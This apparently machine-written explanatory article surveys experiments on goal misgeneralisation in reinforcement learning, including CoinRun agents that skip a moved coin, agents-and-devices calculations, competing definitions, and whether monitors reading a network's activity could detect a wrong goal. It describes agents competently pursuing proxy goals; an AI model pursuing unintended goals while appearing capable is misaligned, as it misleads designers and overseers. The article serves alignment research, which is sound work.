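# Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning: experiments that test whether an agent's goal survives a change of environment

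## The question and the basic design of the experiments

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a machine-learning system stays competent in a changed environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In a typical case, a video-game agent is trained to fetch an object that always lies in the same place. When the experimenters move the object, the agent still dodges every obstacle but goes to the old spot instead of to the object.

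Good training performance cannot rule out goal misgeneralisation, because an agent can earn nearly as much reward during training by pursuing a proxy goal as by pursuing the intended goal. The experiments put trained agents in environments where the two goals call for different behaviour, and record what the agents do.

### How the agents learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a maze task. The maze has eight by eight cells and contains a goal object, such as a red cross. At each turn the agent receives an image of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the object earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode, meaning that attempt at the maze. Every other move earns a reward of −0.1, and the episode also ends after 200 moves. An agent that reaches the object on its twelfth move therefore collects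 −0.1 in total (eleven moves at −0.1, then +1), while one that never reaches it collects −20.

An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a move. Its first moves are close to random. Training then adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. In Brown and Young's experiments, each stage of training lasts three million moves.

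Many agents have two trained parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, if an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. But the actor does not use the estimate when choosing an action. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out that the actor can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as poor.

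Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, stress that once training is finished, the agent's behaviour no longer depends on the reward. The trained network contains some rule that earned reward in the training episodes, and that rule alone determines how the agent behaves in a new environment.

If every episode took place in the same maze, a network could memorise one sequence of moves. Experimenters therefore use a program to generate layouts at random, and each layout is called a level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, mostly used Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games with generated levels. Unless otherwise stated, its agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million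 time steps.

In a distribution shift, the situations an agent meets, or how often it meets them, change between training and test. Experimenters usually measure the effect with a zero-shot test, in which they put the trained agent into the changed environment without training it there first. The agent gets no chance to correct a wrong goal, so its behaviour reflects what it learned in training.

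### A lamp in a corridor

An example environment is a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts each episode in cell 3 and can step left or right. If it reaches a lamp within ten steps, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after ten steps with a reward of 0. The lamp is in cell 5 throughout training.

A policy that amounts to "go to the lamp" and one that amounts to "go to cell 5" both take two steps right and get a reward of 1. More training in this corridor gives no reason to prefer either, because both get the same reward in every episode. The experimenter then moves the lamp to cell 2 and runs a zero-shot test.

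| Policy | Lamp in cell 5 (training) | Lamp in cell 2 (test) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the lamp | Two steps right, reward 1 | One step left, reward 1 | Intended goal survives |
| Go to cell 5 | Two steps right, reward 1 | Two steps right, stays there, reward 0 | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Breaks down when the lamp is elsewhere | Two steps right, reward 1 | Steps left or right at random, reward 1 in about 81% of episodes | Capability failure |

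The bottom row shows a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal in the new environment. Yet it collects far more reward than the competent agent, which walks to cell 5 and never reaches the lamp, because it starts next to the lamp and reaches it by chance within ten steps about four times in five. Distinguishing the two failures therefore requires looking at the agent's behaviour as well as its reward at test.

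Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. They also give a formal test for whether an agent is acting capably towards something, which a later section describes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they do not specify how low the reward must be. This hardly matters in the corridor, but it does matter in a game where an agent can run into the right object by accident.

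An agent's behavioural goal is the goal that best describes what it does. The term implies nothing about what the network represents internally. Its weakness is that anything can be described as having the goal of behaving as it does. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) guard against such empty descriptions by requiring a non-trivial task on which the agent comes close to the best possible score.

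Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the test environment. In the corridor, the agent never needed to step left during training, so perhaps it cannot, and its move to cell 5 might reflect a missing skill as much as a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose to count an agent as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. A missing skill is a less likely explanation in a maze, since most routes need turns in several directions, but it can never be ruled out completely.

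The distinction between the two failures matters because, according to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous one. An agent that has lost its skill can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skill can use it to reach bad states that no random sequence of moves would find. The corridor is a mild example, in which the skilled agent does worse than the one that wanders.

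Reward misspecification is a separate problem, in which the training reward favours something the designers did not want. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to reach the lamp but mistakenly gave the reward for standing in cell 5. After the lamp has moved, the agent still walks to cell 5, as it does under goal misgeneralisation, but here the walk earns full reward. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to tell the two problems apart, since the unwanted behaviour scores highly on the training reward under reward misspecification but poorly under goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is incorrect under reward misspecification, whereas under goal misgeneralisation it is correct but fits several goals equally well.

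### The common design

Most of the experiments follow the corridor's plan, in richer surroundings:

1. Build training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal, or nearly the same.
2. Run a zero-shot test in distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal costs reward under the intended goal.
3. Check that the agent's skill is still there. Does it avoid obstacles, find its way, and arrive somewhere?
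4. Record, over many levels, which goal the behaviour serves.

The third step is the main difference between these experiments and ordinary robustness tests, which measure only how far performance drops. To illustrate a plain failure of skill, Shah and colleagues flip a trained agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down. The agent gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. It generalises badly, but no goal explains its behaviour, so they do not count this as goal misgeneralisation.

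The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. "Go to cell 5", "keep moving right" and "touch the end wall" all describe the corridor agent. If the corridor were lengthened to seven cells, an agent with the first goal would stop in cell 5, but agents with the other two would both continue to the end wall, so the test could not distinguish between them. A behavioural goal is therefore a hypothesis, supported only to the extent that it has been tested against alternatives. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and require only that some plausible proxy goal fits the behaviour and differs from the intended goal.

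The first step, in which experimenters arrange for two goals to coincide, also limits what they can conclude. If the agent turns out to pursue the wrong goal, they have shown that this can happen, but they have learned little about how often it happens when nobody arranges the coincidence. Shah and colleagues make the same point about many of their own examples.

### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

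Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralisation can arise.

The first condition is that training varies enough for the agent to learn robust skills. The corridor strictly fails this condition because every episode starts in cell 3, so a network can earn full reward by memorising "right, right". If that agent starts in cell 1, it stops in cell 3, which has no lamp and is not a sensible destination. This is a capability failure. Only an agent that has trained from many starting points has a skill that could survive the change and be used to pursue the wrong goal.

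The second condition is that a proxy exists, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but correlates much less, or even negatively, at test. A policy that earned high reward in training must have pursued a goal that correlated with the reward there. If the policy pursues something other than the intended goal at test, that correlation must have weakened or reversed.

The first condition requires variety in whatever builds skill, but the second may still hold despite that variety. Training in a hundred thousand corridors of different lengths, with different obstacles, would make an agent very good at getting through corridors. If the lamp were in the last cell of every one, going to the lamp would still always mean going to the last cell.

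Training can fail to separate two goals even when one earns slightly more reward than the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training in which levels that distinguish the goals occur, but rarely. For example, if the lamp is in cell 2 in one training episode out of a hundred, "go to cell 5" earns 0.99 on average and "go to the lamp" earns 1. Training that only approximately maximises average reward can then produce an agent with either goal.

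Both conditions can hold and the agent can still learn the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. It then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may head for a blue door or for a red object, and its training record is the same either way. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when several fit the data. Shah and colleagues add that it depends on chance, such as the random values of the network's initial weights.

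Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because simpler features of the observation identify them or because they give more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, where food is a much more frequent signal than the number of one's descendants, and people tend to care more about food. But we can't predict from this which proxy a particular agent will learn, or whether it will learn one at all. Langosco and colleagues regard the two conditions as weak, since almost every real problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. If they are right, the conditions exclude very little, and the interesting question becomes which goal agents learn.

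### Where the idea and its name came from

The distinction predates the experiments. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) connects it to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign failures, in which a system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Mikulik suggested splitting robustness into two quantities, capability and alignment. More robustness is then not always better, because for some systems, he wrote, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He acknowledged that neither quantity had an obvious measure yet.

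His note grew out of work on the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which was mainly about a narrower case in which a trained network itself runs a search, comparing possible plans by an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the problem of matching its objective to the training objective "inner alignment". Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both say that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a network that performs no internal search, and the experiments by themselves are not evidence of such a search.

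Soon afterwards, Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives differ and looking for cases in which it competently pursues a proxy. This is almost the complete design common to these experiments. Langosco and colleagues later found this behaviour in Procgen agents that were ordinary feedforward networks, although Hubinger had expected that it might need a network with an optimisation procedure built in. Two of their environments come from proposals of this period, a maze with a relocated target from Hubinger and a maze of keys and chests from Matthew Barnett.

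In June 2021 Jack Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco described the Procgen experiments on the forum LessWrong and linked to a public paper version. They called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, used the same name. Readers might confuse this name with reward misspecification, which is partly why the 2022 paper replaced it with "goal misgeneralisation", a term Rohin Shah had proposed. "Goal" in the new name covers any goal-directed behaviour, not only reaching a place.

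## CoinRun: the coin is moved

Langosco and colleagues first applied this design to CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. In the Procgen version, documented in *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the character must get past saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, all of which are deadly. An episode ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward.

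Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on their standard 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The terrain and hazards differed from level to level, so the agent had to learn to jump and dodge on any level. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. The network received only the current image and kept no memory of earlier ones.

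In the zero-shot test, the coin appeared in random places that the character could still reach. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it often ran or jumped past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Sometimes it touched the coin on the way, apparently by accident.

jbkjr and Langosco also tried the moved coin on a CoinRun agent that researchers at OpenAI had trained and published earlier, and it behaved in the same way. This makes it less likely that the result came from some quirk of their own training. The replication was not perfectly clean, though. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the published agent, pointed out that it had trained on an older version of CoinRun, which painted information about the character's velocity onto the picture. The agent therefore faced two changes at once, and its skill survived both.

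### How many coins does an indifferent agent collect?

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it fairly often, because the character has to cross the level from left to right and the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens, using a simple program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program ignores coins and hazards, yet it got the coin in 55.50% of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent trained in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 such levels. Because the two rates are so close, the trained agent's score is only weak evidence that it pursues the coin.

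Langosco and colleagues dealt with the problem by leaving the coin in the level but removing it from the image the agent receives. An agent can't steer towards a coin it can't see, so it touches an invisible coin only by accident. The rate at which it misses invisible coins is therefore the rate to expect from an equally skilled agent that ignores coins. If it misses visible coins just as often, seeing the coin makes no difference to how often it reaches it.

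Hiding the coin gives a better baseline than a program that moves right blindly, because it keeps the agent's skill the same on both sides of the comparison. A blind program differs from a trained agent in two ways: it doesn't pursue the coin, and it can't avoid hazards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that skill explains their agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points, because an agent that survives longer passes more coins. That is plausible, but skill can also make an agent miss coins, as when it jumps over a ledge and the coin on it.

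Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often when it was visible than in the baseline, where it was hidden. If they had simply been running to the end, hiding the coin would have made no difference, so seeing it must have changed their behaviour. Perhaps the coin attracted them weakly, but they usually kept going right out of habit. Or perhaps an unfamiliar object in the middle of a level changed the timing of their jumps, which made them touch it more often. Both explanations are consistent with the miss rates.

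Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a different training algorithm and found no such gap. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not, averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their set-up also differed in several ways that might matter. For instance, their network had a memory, and they let each coin fall until it landed on something solid. Whatever the reason for the different results, some trained agents respond slightly to the coin, while others ignore it almost completely.

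### A few misplaced coins in training

If the agent learns the wrong goal because the coin is always in the same place, occasionally moving it during training should help. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents, each with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always in a random place, and counted how often the agent reached the end without collecting the coin.

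The rate of these failures fell as the share of random coins rose, mostly at the first step. A forum commenter, adamShimi, estimated from the paper's chart that placing the coin randomly 2% of the time cut the failures to about a third.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training episodes only slightly reduces the reward of an agent that simply runs right, because it still collects many of those coins. If it misses about 41% of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it misses the coin in about 0.8% of all training episodes. This lowers its average reward by less than a tenth of a point per episode, out of a possible 10. That difference was apparently enough to change what most of these agents did.

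One possible reason is that these episodes last so long. An agent that touches the coin ends the episode at once, while one that misses it and reaches the end wall may stay there until step 1,000. If an ordinary episode takes about 100 steps and the agent misses the coin in 0.8% of episodes, those episodes would take up about 8% of all training steps. The agent would spend those steps at the wall, learning that being there earns nothing, and it might also reach the coin by chance and be rewarded. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the effect of a 2% share depends partly on CoinRun's rules for ending an episode. In later experiments, covered below, small shares of distinguishing levels were sometimes not enough.

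Another limitation of the series is that agents trained with randomly placed coins had already seen the kind of level they were tested on. Their success shows that they learned to handle such levels, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would pursue the coin in a new kind of situation.

Shah and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence on that question. They varied how far the coin could move, rather than how often it moved. In one condition, the coin appeared with equal probability anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained this way collected coins placed anywhere in the level, including the left and middle parts, where they had never encountered one. Of the two possible goals, "go to the end" and "get the coin", only the second explains this behaviour.

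The two experiments differ in how often and how far the coin moved. In Koch and colleagues' 2% condition, the coin rarely moved, but it could move anywhere. In Shah and colleagues' condition, it lay short of the end in most training levels, but only by a short distance. Neither experiment shows whether moving the coin a short way on rare occasions would be enough, which may be the more realistic case when designers don't know which feature of training to vary.

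### Did the agent keep its skill?

Koch and colleagues also counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end. These failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins in training rose. adamShimi wondered whether a few such coins teach an agent that it must do something more complicated than go right, but don't give it enough practice to do it well. Pursuing the coin may also be more dangerous, since a coin away from the direct route can lead the character past additional hazards.

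The rise in deaths could explain some of the improvement. An agent that dies on the way can't reach the end without the coin, so more deaths would by themselves reduce the number of goal failures. The share of surviving agents that missed the coin would be more informative.

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured skill on the training levels and goal failure on the levels with moved coins. Good performance on the training levels shows that an agent learned to run and dodge, but not that it kept this skill after the coin moved, which the diagnosis of goal misgeneralisation requires. For example, a coin on a ledge might disrupt the agent's jump. The videos and the many runs to the end of the level make a general loss of skill very unlikely, but they don't rule out a partial one.

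An experimenter could check this fairly simply by running an agent twice on identical terrain, once with the coin at the end and once with it moved, and comparing how often it died. This is possible because CoinRun builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The comparison should cover only the stretch before the moved coin, because an agent that touches the coin ends the episode and avoids the hazards beyond it.

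Armstrong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence in a paper that mainly demonstrates a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, meant to correct the agent's goal. The agent first explores 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. The method then constructs two candidate rewards that both fit the original training, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin. It shows a human a picture typical of each, and the human picks the coin. After another 100,000 training steps on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and would turn back for a coin it had passed.

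Those extra steps are one two-thousandth of the 200 million in standard training. Shah and colleagues count a skill as present if a little tuning brings it out. By that standard, an agent with ordinary CoinRun training probably has the skill to get moved coins and lacks only the goal. However, the evidence comes from a company testing its own product, and other researchers can't inspect the algorithm.

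The same result suggests that the wrong goal does not explain every missed coin. The corrected agent still failed in about 28% of levels, compared with 41% for the standard agent, so changing the goal removed just under a third of the failures. More training might have reduced failures further, but some of those that remained were presumably deaths. The rate of missed coins therefore includes failures from ordinary incompetence as well as from wrong goals, even though CoinRun is the experiment researchers most often use to illustrate the difference.

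For their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues produced a clear capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's observations. This shows that either a CoinRun agent's capabilities or its goal can fail to generalise, depending on what the experimenters change. Changing the contrast alters how everything looks, including the hazards, whereas moving the coin leaves the hazards looking as they did in training. But the demonstration can't replace a count of deaths on the levels with moved coins, because an agent might cope badly with altered contrast and well with a moved coin, or the other way round.

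### Coin, wall or rightward movement

Moving the coin shows that "get the coin" describes the agent badly, but several other descriptions still fit. The agent might be trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or it might just be moving right. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent. Both descriptions fit that behaviour, because an agent that only moves right can't get past the wall.

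Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall passable. The three candidate goals lead to different predictions:

| Behavioural goal | Coin in mid-level | Solid end wall, coin behind the agent | Passable end wall, no coin beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Turns back | Has no reason to go through |
| Reach the wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall | Stops at the wall |
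| Move right | Runs past the coin | Keeps pushing right | Goes through and continues |

The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "reach the wall".

The result is slightly less decisive than it looks, because the agent never had to learn to stop. Training episodes ended when it touched the coin, so nothing it did after reaching the end of the level could affect its reward. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall, but which hadn't learned what to do afterwards, might also run straight through. Still, explaining the behaviour as "move right" doesn't require this extra assumption. The next section discusses whether such a simple rule should be called a goal.

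The critic seems to have learned to associate reward with the end wall. jbkjr and Langosco tracked its estimate of future reward through one episode with a moved coin. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the end wall came into view. One episode is little evidence, so Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's estimate would respond to a small change in each part of the picture. The end wall had a large influence in both training and test levels, while the coin, the enemies and the saws did only occasionally.

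The maps are hard to interpret in detail. They sometimes indicate that a deadly saw raises the critic's estimate, which makes little sense, so Langosco and colleagues used the size of each influence and ignored its direction. They concluded from the maps only that the wall appeared to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin did, and that the coin might still have some effect. They tested the coin's role more directly by comparing the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin on 950 images. However much the coin matters, the critic differs from the actor, which runs straight through the wall even though the critic's estimate responds strongly to it.

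The two parts of the network were trained together on the same rewards, but they probably diverged because they had different things to learn. The critic has to estimate from a single picture how much reward is still to come. In Langosco and colleagues' training, a reward loses only 0.1% of its value for each step of delay, so a coin 100 steps away is still worth about 90% of its full value. The risk of dying before reaching the coin probably matters more. That risk has almost gone by the time the end wall appears, so the wall was a very useful sign for the critic.

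The actor had less need than the critic for information about the distance to the end of the level, because on almost every screen the correct action was some way of moving further right without dying. The two were consistent enough in training because moving right always led to the wall, and the wall always had a coin beside it. The actor does not use the critic's output when it chooses an action, so the two could diverge once the levels changed.

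### Does the network register the coin at all?

An agent that passes the coin might still recognise it, or it might have stopped recognising coins altogether. The difference matters for detecting a wrong goal during use. If the network still represents the coin, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity could flag a problem.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help. The agent had trained with the coin at the end of the level. Whenever it was much less certain of its next action than it had usually been in training, a second agent, which had trained with moved coins, chose the action instead. The first agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the wrong place. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments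 worked better, probably because some of the help then came early enough to be useful.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more networks, on the levels with moved coins, to decide when the second agent should take over. The first received the game picture. It handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent, so the picture contained the information it needed. The other network received only the original agent's internal activity, from the layer just before the output. It handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

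This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was a good strategy whether or not information about the coin was available. The second network might have learned that strategy and ignored weak information about the coin, much as the original agent learned to move right. Training a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the agent's internal activity would be a more direct test.

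Earlier work on OpenAI's published agent had found a feature in the network that appeared to detect coins on ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis with moved coins, they found several features that responded to coins together with other things, such as saws or coloured ground, and none that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. They called the result inconclusive. Hilton added that the method displays only the most extreme examples of each feature, so coins can appear in most of those examples even if they have little effect on the feature.

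Making the coin invisible also tests whether information about it reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. If none does, hiding the coin cannot change how often the agent misses it. Shah and colleagues' agents did equally well with the coin hidden, which is consistent with none reaching it. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed invisible coins more often than visible ones, so at least some of them must have registered the coin.

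## A gridworld test for telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In the CoinRun experiments, people diagnosed a wrong goal largely by watching the agent and judging that it still played well. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which calculates whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour better than a set of simple reactions does. They tried it in a gridworld, an environment where an agent moves one square at a time on a grid.

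### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had developed the underlying method in *Agents and Devices*. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we explain some systems mechanically and others by attributing beliefs and goals to them, depending on which works better. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path curves. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of a strong Go-playing network than a list of the network's internal numbers, even if the network only reacts to the board and never searches ahead. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

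Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. In their terms, a device is a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right", and an agent is a system that takes the best available route to some goal. Both can make mistakes. Since many tables and many goals are possible, the calculation averages over all of them, weighting each by its prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before anyone saw the behaviour. The two averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture:

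- Agent mixture: P(path | agent) = sum over all goals of P(goal) × P(path | goal)
- Device mixture: P(path | device) = sum over all tables of P(table) × P(path | table)

P(path | goal) is the probability that a system pursuing that goal would take exactly the observed path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is P(path | agent) divided by the sum of the two mixtures, P(path | agent) and P(path | device).

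Langosco and colleagues' formal definition adds a condition on reward. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does.

Taken literally, this rule also covers some agents that have the right goal but pursue it badly. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, and the agent mixture still explains its path far better than the device mixture does. If every step reduced its reward, such a system could earn very little while heading for the right place. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition excludes this case because it requires the agent to appear to optimise a different reward. Applying that requirement formally means calculating which goal best explains the path. In their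 formula, the probability of a goal, given the path, is proportional to P(path | goal) × P(goal).

### Four kinds of path

The gridworld is 20 by 20 squares, with walls between some of them, and the agent has four possible moves. Langosco and colleagues chose a usual start and goal square, then wrote scripts to generate four kinds of path. Orseau, who had joined the project, ran the calculation.

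The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, with equal prior probabilities, plus the actual goal of the episode. The devices had much less information and could detect only whether the square directly ahead, in the direction of their last move, was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. For both mixtures, the calculation averaged over every possible error rate.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the two mixtures, so a lower score means a better explanation.

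| Kind of path | What the script does | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Goal in its usual square; shortest route there from a random start | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Goal moved; shortest route to the old goal square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Goal in its usual square; random moves from a random start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
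| Robust | Goal moved; shortest route to the new goal square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The script for a capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the shortest route from the usual start to the usual goal, it follows that route to the end.

For the misgeneralising path, the scores differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as high as the device mixture does. With equal priors, the probability of an agent is 8,000,000/8,000,001, or about 0.9999999. The table's 0.9999 must be a cut-off value.

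For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in favour of the device mixture. That makes the device mixture e^3, or about 20, times as probable, so the probability of an agent should be 1/21, or 0.047. The published value is 0.0674. Rounding could explain the discrepancy, because the scores are given as whole numbers and each can be off by a half. The true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4, which would put the probability anywhere from 0.12 down to 0.02.

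The verdict on the lost skill is thus much less secure than the other three, and also less informative than the word "device" suggests. Blind guessing, with a probability of a quarter for each of the four moves, would score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 on a path of 50 steps. The device mixture scored 69, so its predictions apparently reflect no mechanism behind the moves. The agent mixture did only slightly worse, because an agent that makes enough mistakes also moves at random. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with scores of 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture.

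The three goal-directed paths have much wider margins because a destination is a compact description of a route. For a winding route of 20 moves with no equally short alternative, specifying the destination among 400 equally likely squares adds ln 400, or about 6, to the score. A device that could detect its exact position could also reproduce the route, but its table would need a correct entry for each of the 20 squares on the way. If all four moves are equally likely beforehand, those entries add 20 × ln 4, or about 28. The devices in the experiment couldn't do even this, because they had no information about their position.

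As the table shows, only the reward distinguishes a misgeneralising policy from a robust one. Both go straight to a square, and the calculation classes both as agents with near certainty.

None of these paths came from a trained agent. Langosco and colleagues designed the misgeneralising path to resemble what they had seen their maze agents do, and made it a perfect route to one of the candidate goal squares. The experiment therefore shows only that, with these priors, the definition's formulas classify four clear cases as people would. It provides no evidence that trained agents misgeneralise, and it doesn't show how the test would classify a policy with partly damaged skills, such as a CoinRun agent that dies more often once the coin has moved.

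Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to their Procgen agents, and they acknowledge that it has limited practical use. A sensible prior over goals is hard to write down for a complex environment, and the calculation soon becomes too large. P(path | goal) is also hard to estimate. In principle, one could train a new agent for each candidate goal and record how often it takes the observed path, but this would require too much compute.

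### Could the system have done what the designers wanted?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by what the model does in the new environment, before and after a little tuning, rather than by comparing probabilities. Before tuning, its behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, meaning that it does the corresponding task well. A little tuning must then be enough for it to achieve the intended goal. For a convincing example, they require the model to behave well in training but badly in a zero-shot test, to keep clear capabilities in that test, and to come close to the best possible score on some non-trivial task.

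The two definitions can classify a system differently when it lacks information it needs. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that weights three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. Changing the weights can make it choose the most expensive option, but no weights can make it choose the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for the number of daytime flights.

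Suppose the designers reward the assistant exactly for choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, and in training this option is always also the cheapest. The assistant learns to choose the cheapest. Later, the option with the fewest daytime flights is no longer the cheapest, and the assistant keeps booking cheap daytime flights. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the reward is low and "choose the cheapest" predicts every booking. It is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because no quick tuning could produce the intended behaviour.

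Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Shah and colleagues' answer is more useful for repairing the assistant, because more varied training wouldn't help a system that can't detect daytime flights. The missing feature matters less if the concern is the harm a system could do, because the assistant is skilfully pursuing the wrong thing in either case.

Shah and colleagues' definition is also easier to apply to a large network, since it needs no list of goals with prior probabilities. But they set no limit on how much tuning is allowed before it starts to teach a new skill instead of revealing one the network already has.

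### Always pressing "right": a goal or a reflex?

Both definitions are hard to apply to very simple behaviour. For example, suppose a policy is trained in an empty corridor of six cells with a lamp at the right-hand end, and the lamp is then moved to cell 1. The policy starts in cell 2 and presses "right" four times, which takes it to cell 6, although it could have pressed "left" or stayed put. Its behaviour could be described as pursuing the goal of reaching the right-hand end or as a reflex to press "right".

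A simplified version of the agents-and-devices calculation, which assumes no mistakes, can be done by hand. The cell ahead is empty at each of the four steps, so only one entry in a device's table matters. If the three options are equally likely, a third of all tables have "right" as that entry and predict the whole path, so the device mixture is 1/3. Suppose the agent's goal is equally likely to be any of the five cells other than the starting cell. Only an agent with cell 6 as its goal would press "right" four times, so the agent mixture is 1/5. The probability of an agent is therefore (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 3/8, which makes a reflex somewhat more likely.

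That answer is sensitive to the number of candidate goals. If the corridor had 21 cells, the device mixture would still be 1/3, but there would be 20 candidate goals, and the probability of an agent would fall to 3/23, or 13%. If the experimenter counted only the two ends of the corridor as possible goals, the probability of an agent would be 3/5 at any length, and the same four presses would count as goal misgeneralisation even though the policy had not changed.

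Orseau and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness. One system followed the walls of its gridworld, turning whenever it met one. The device mixture scored 20.09 and the agent mixture 45.55, so they classified the system as a device, though they admitted that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. But their list of candidate goals contained only four coloured balloons, so they never tested whether avoiding walls was the system's goal.

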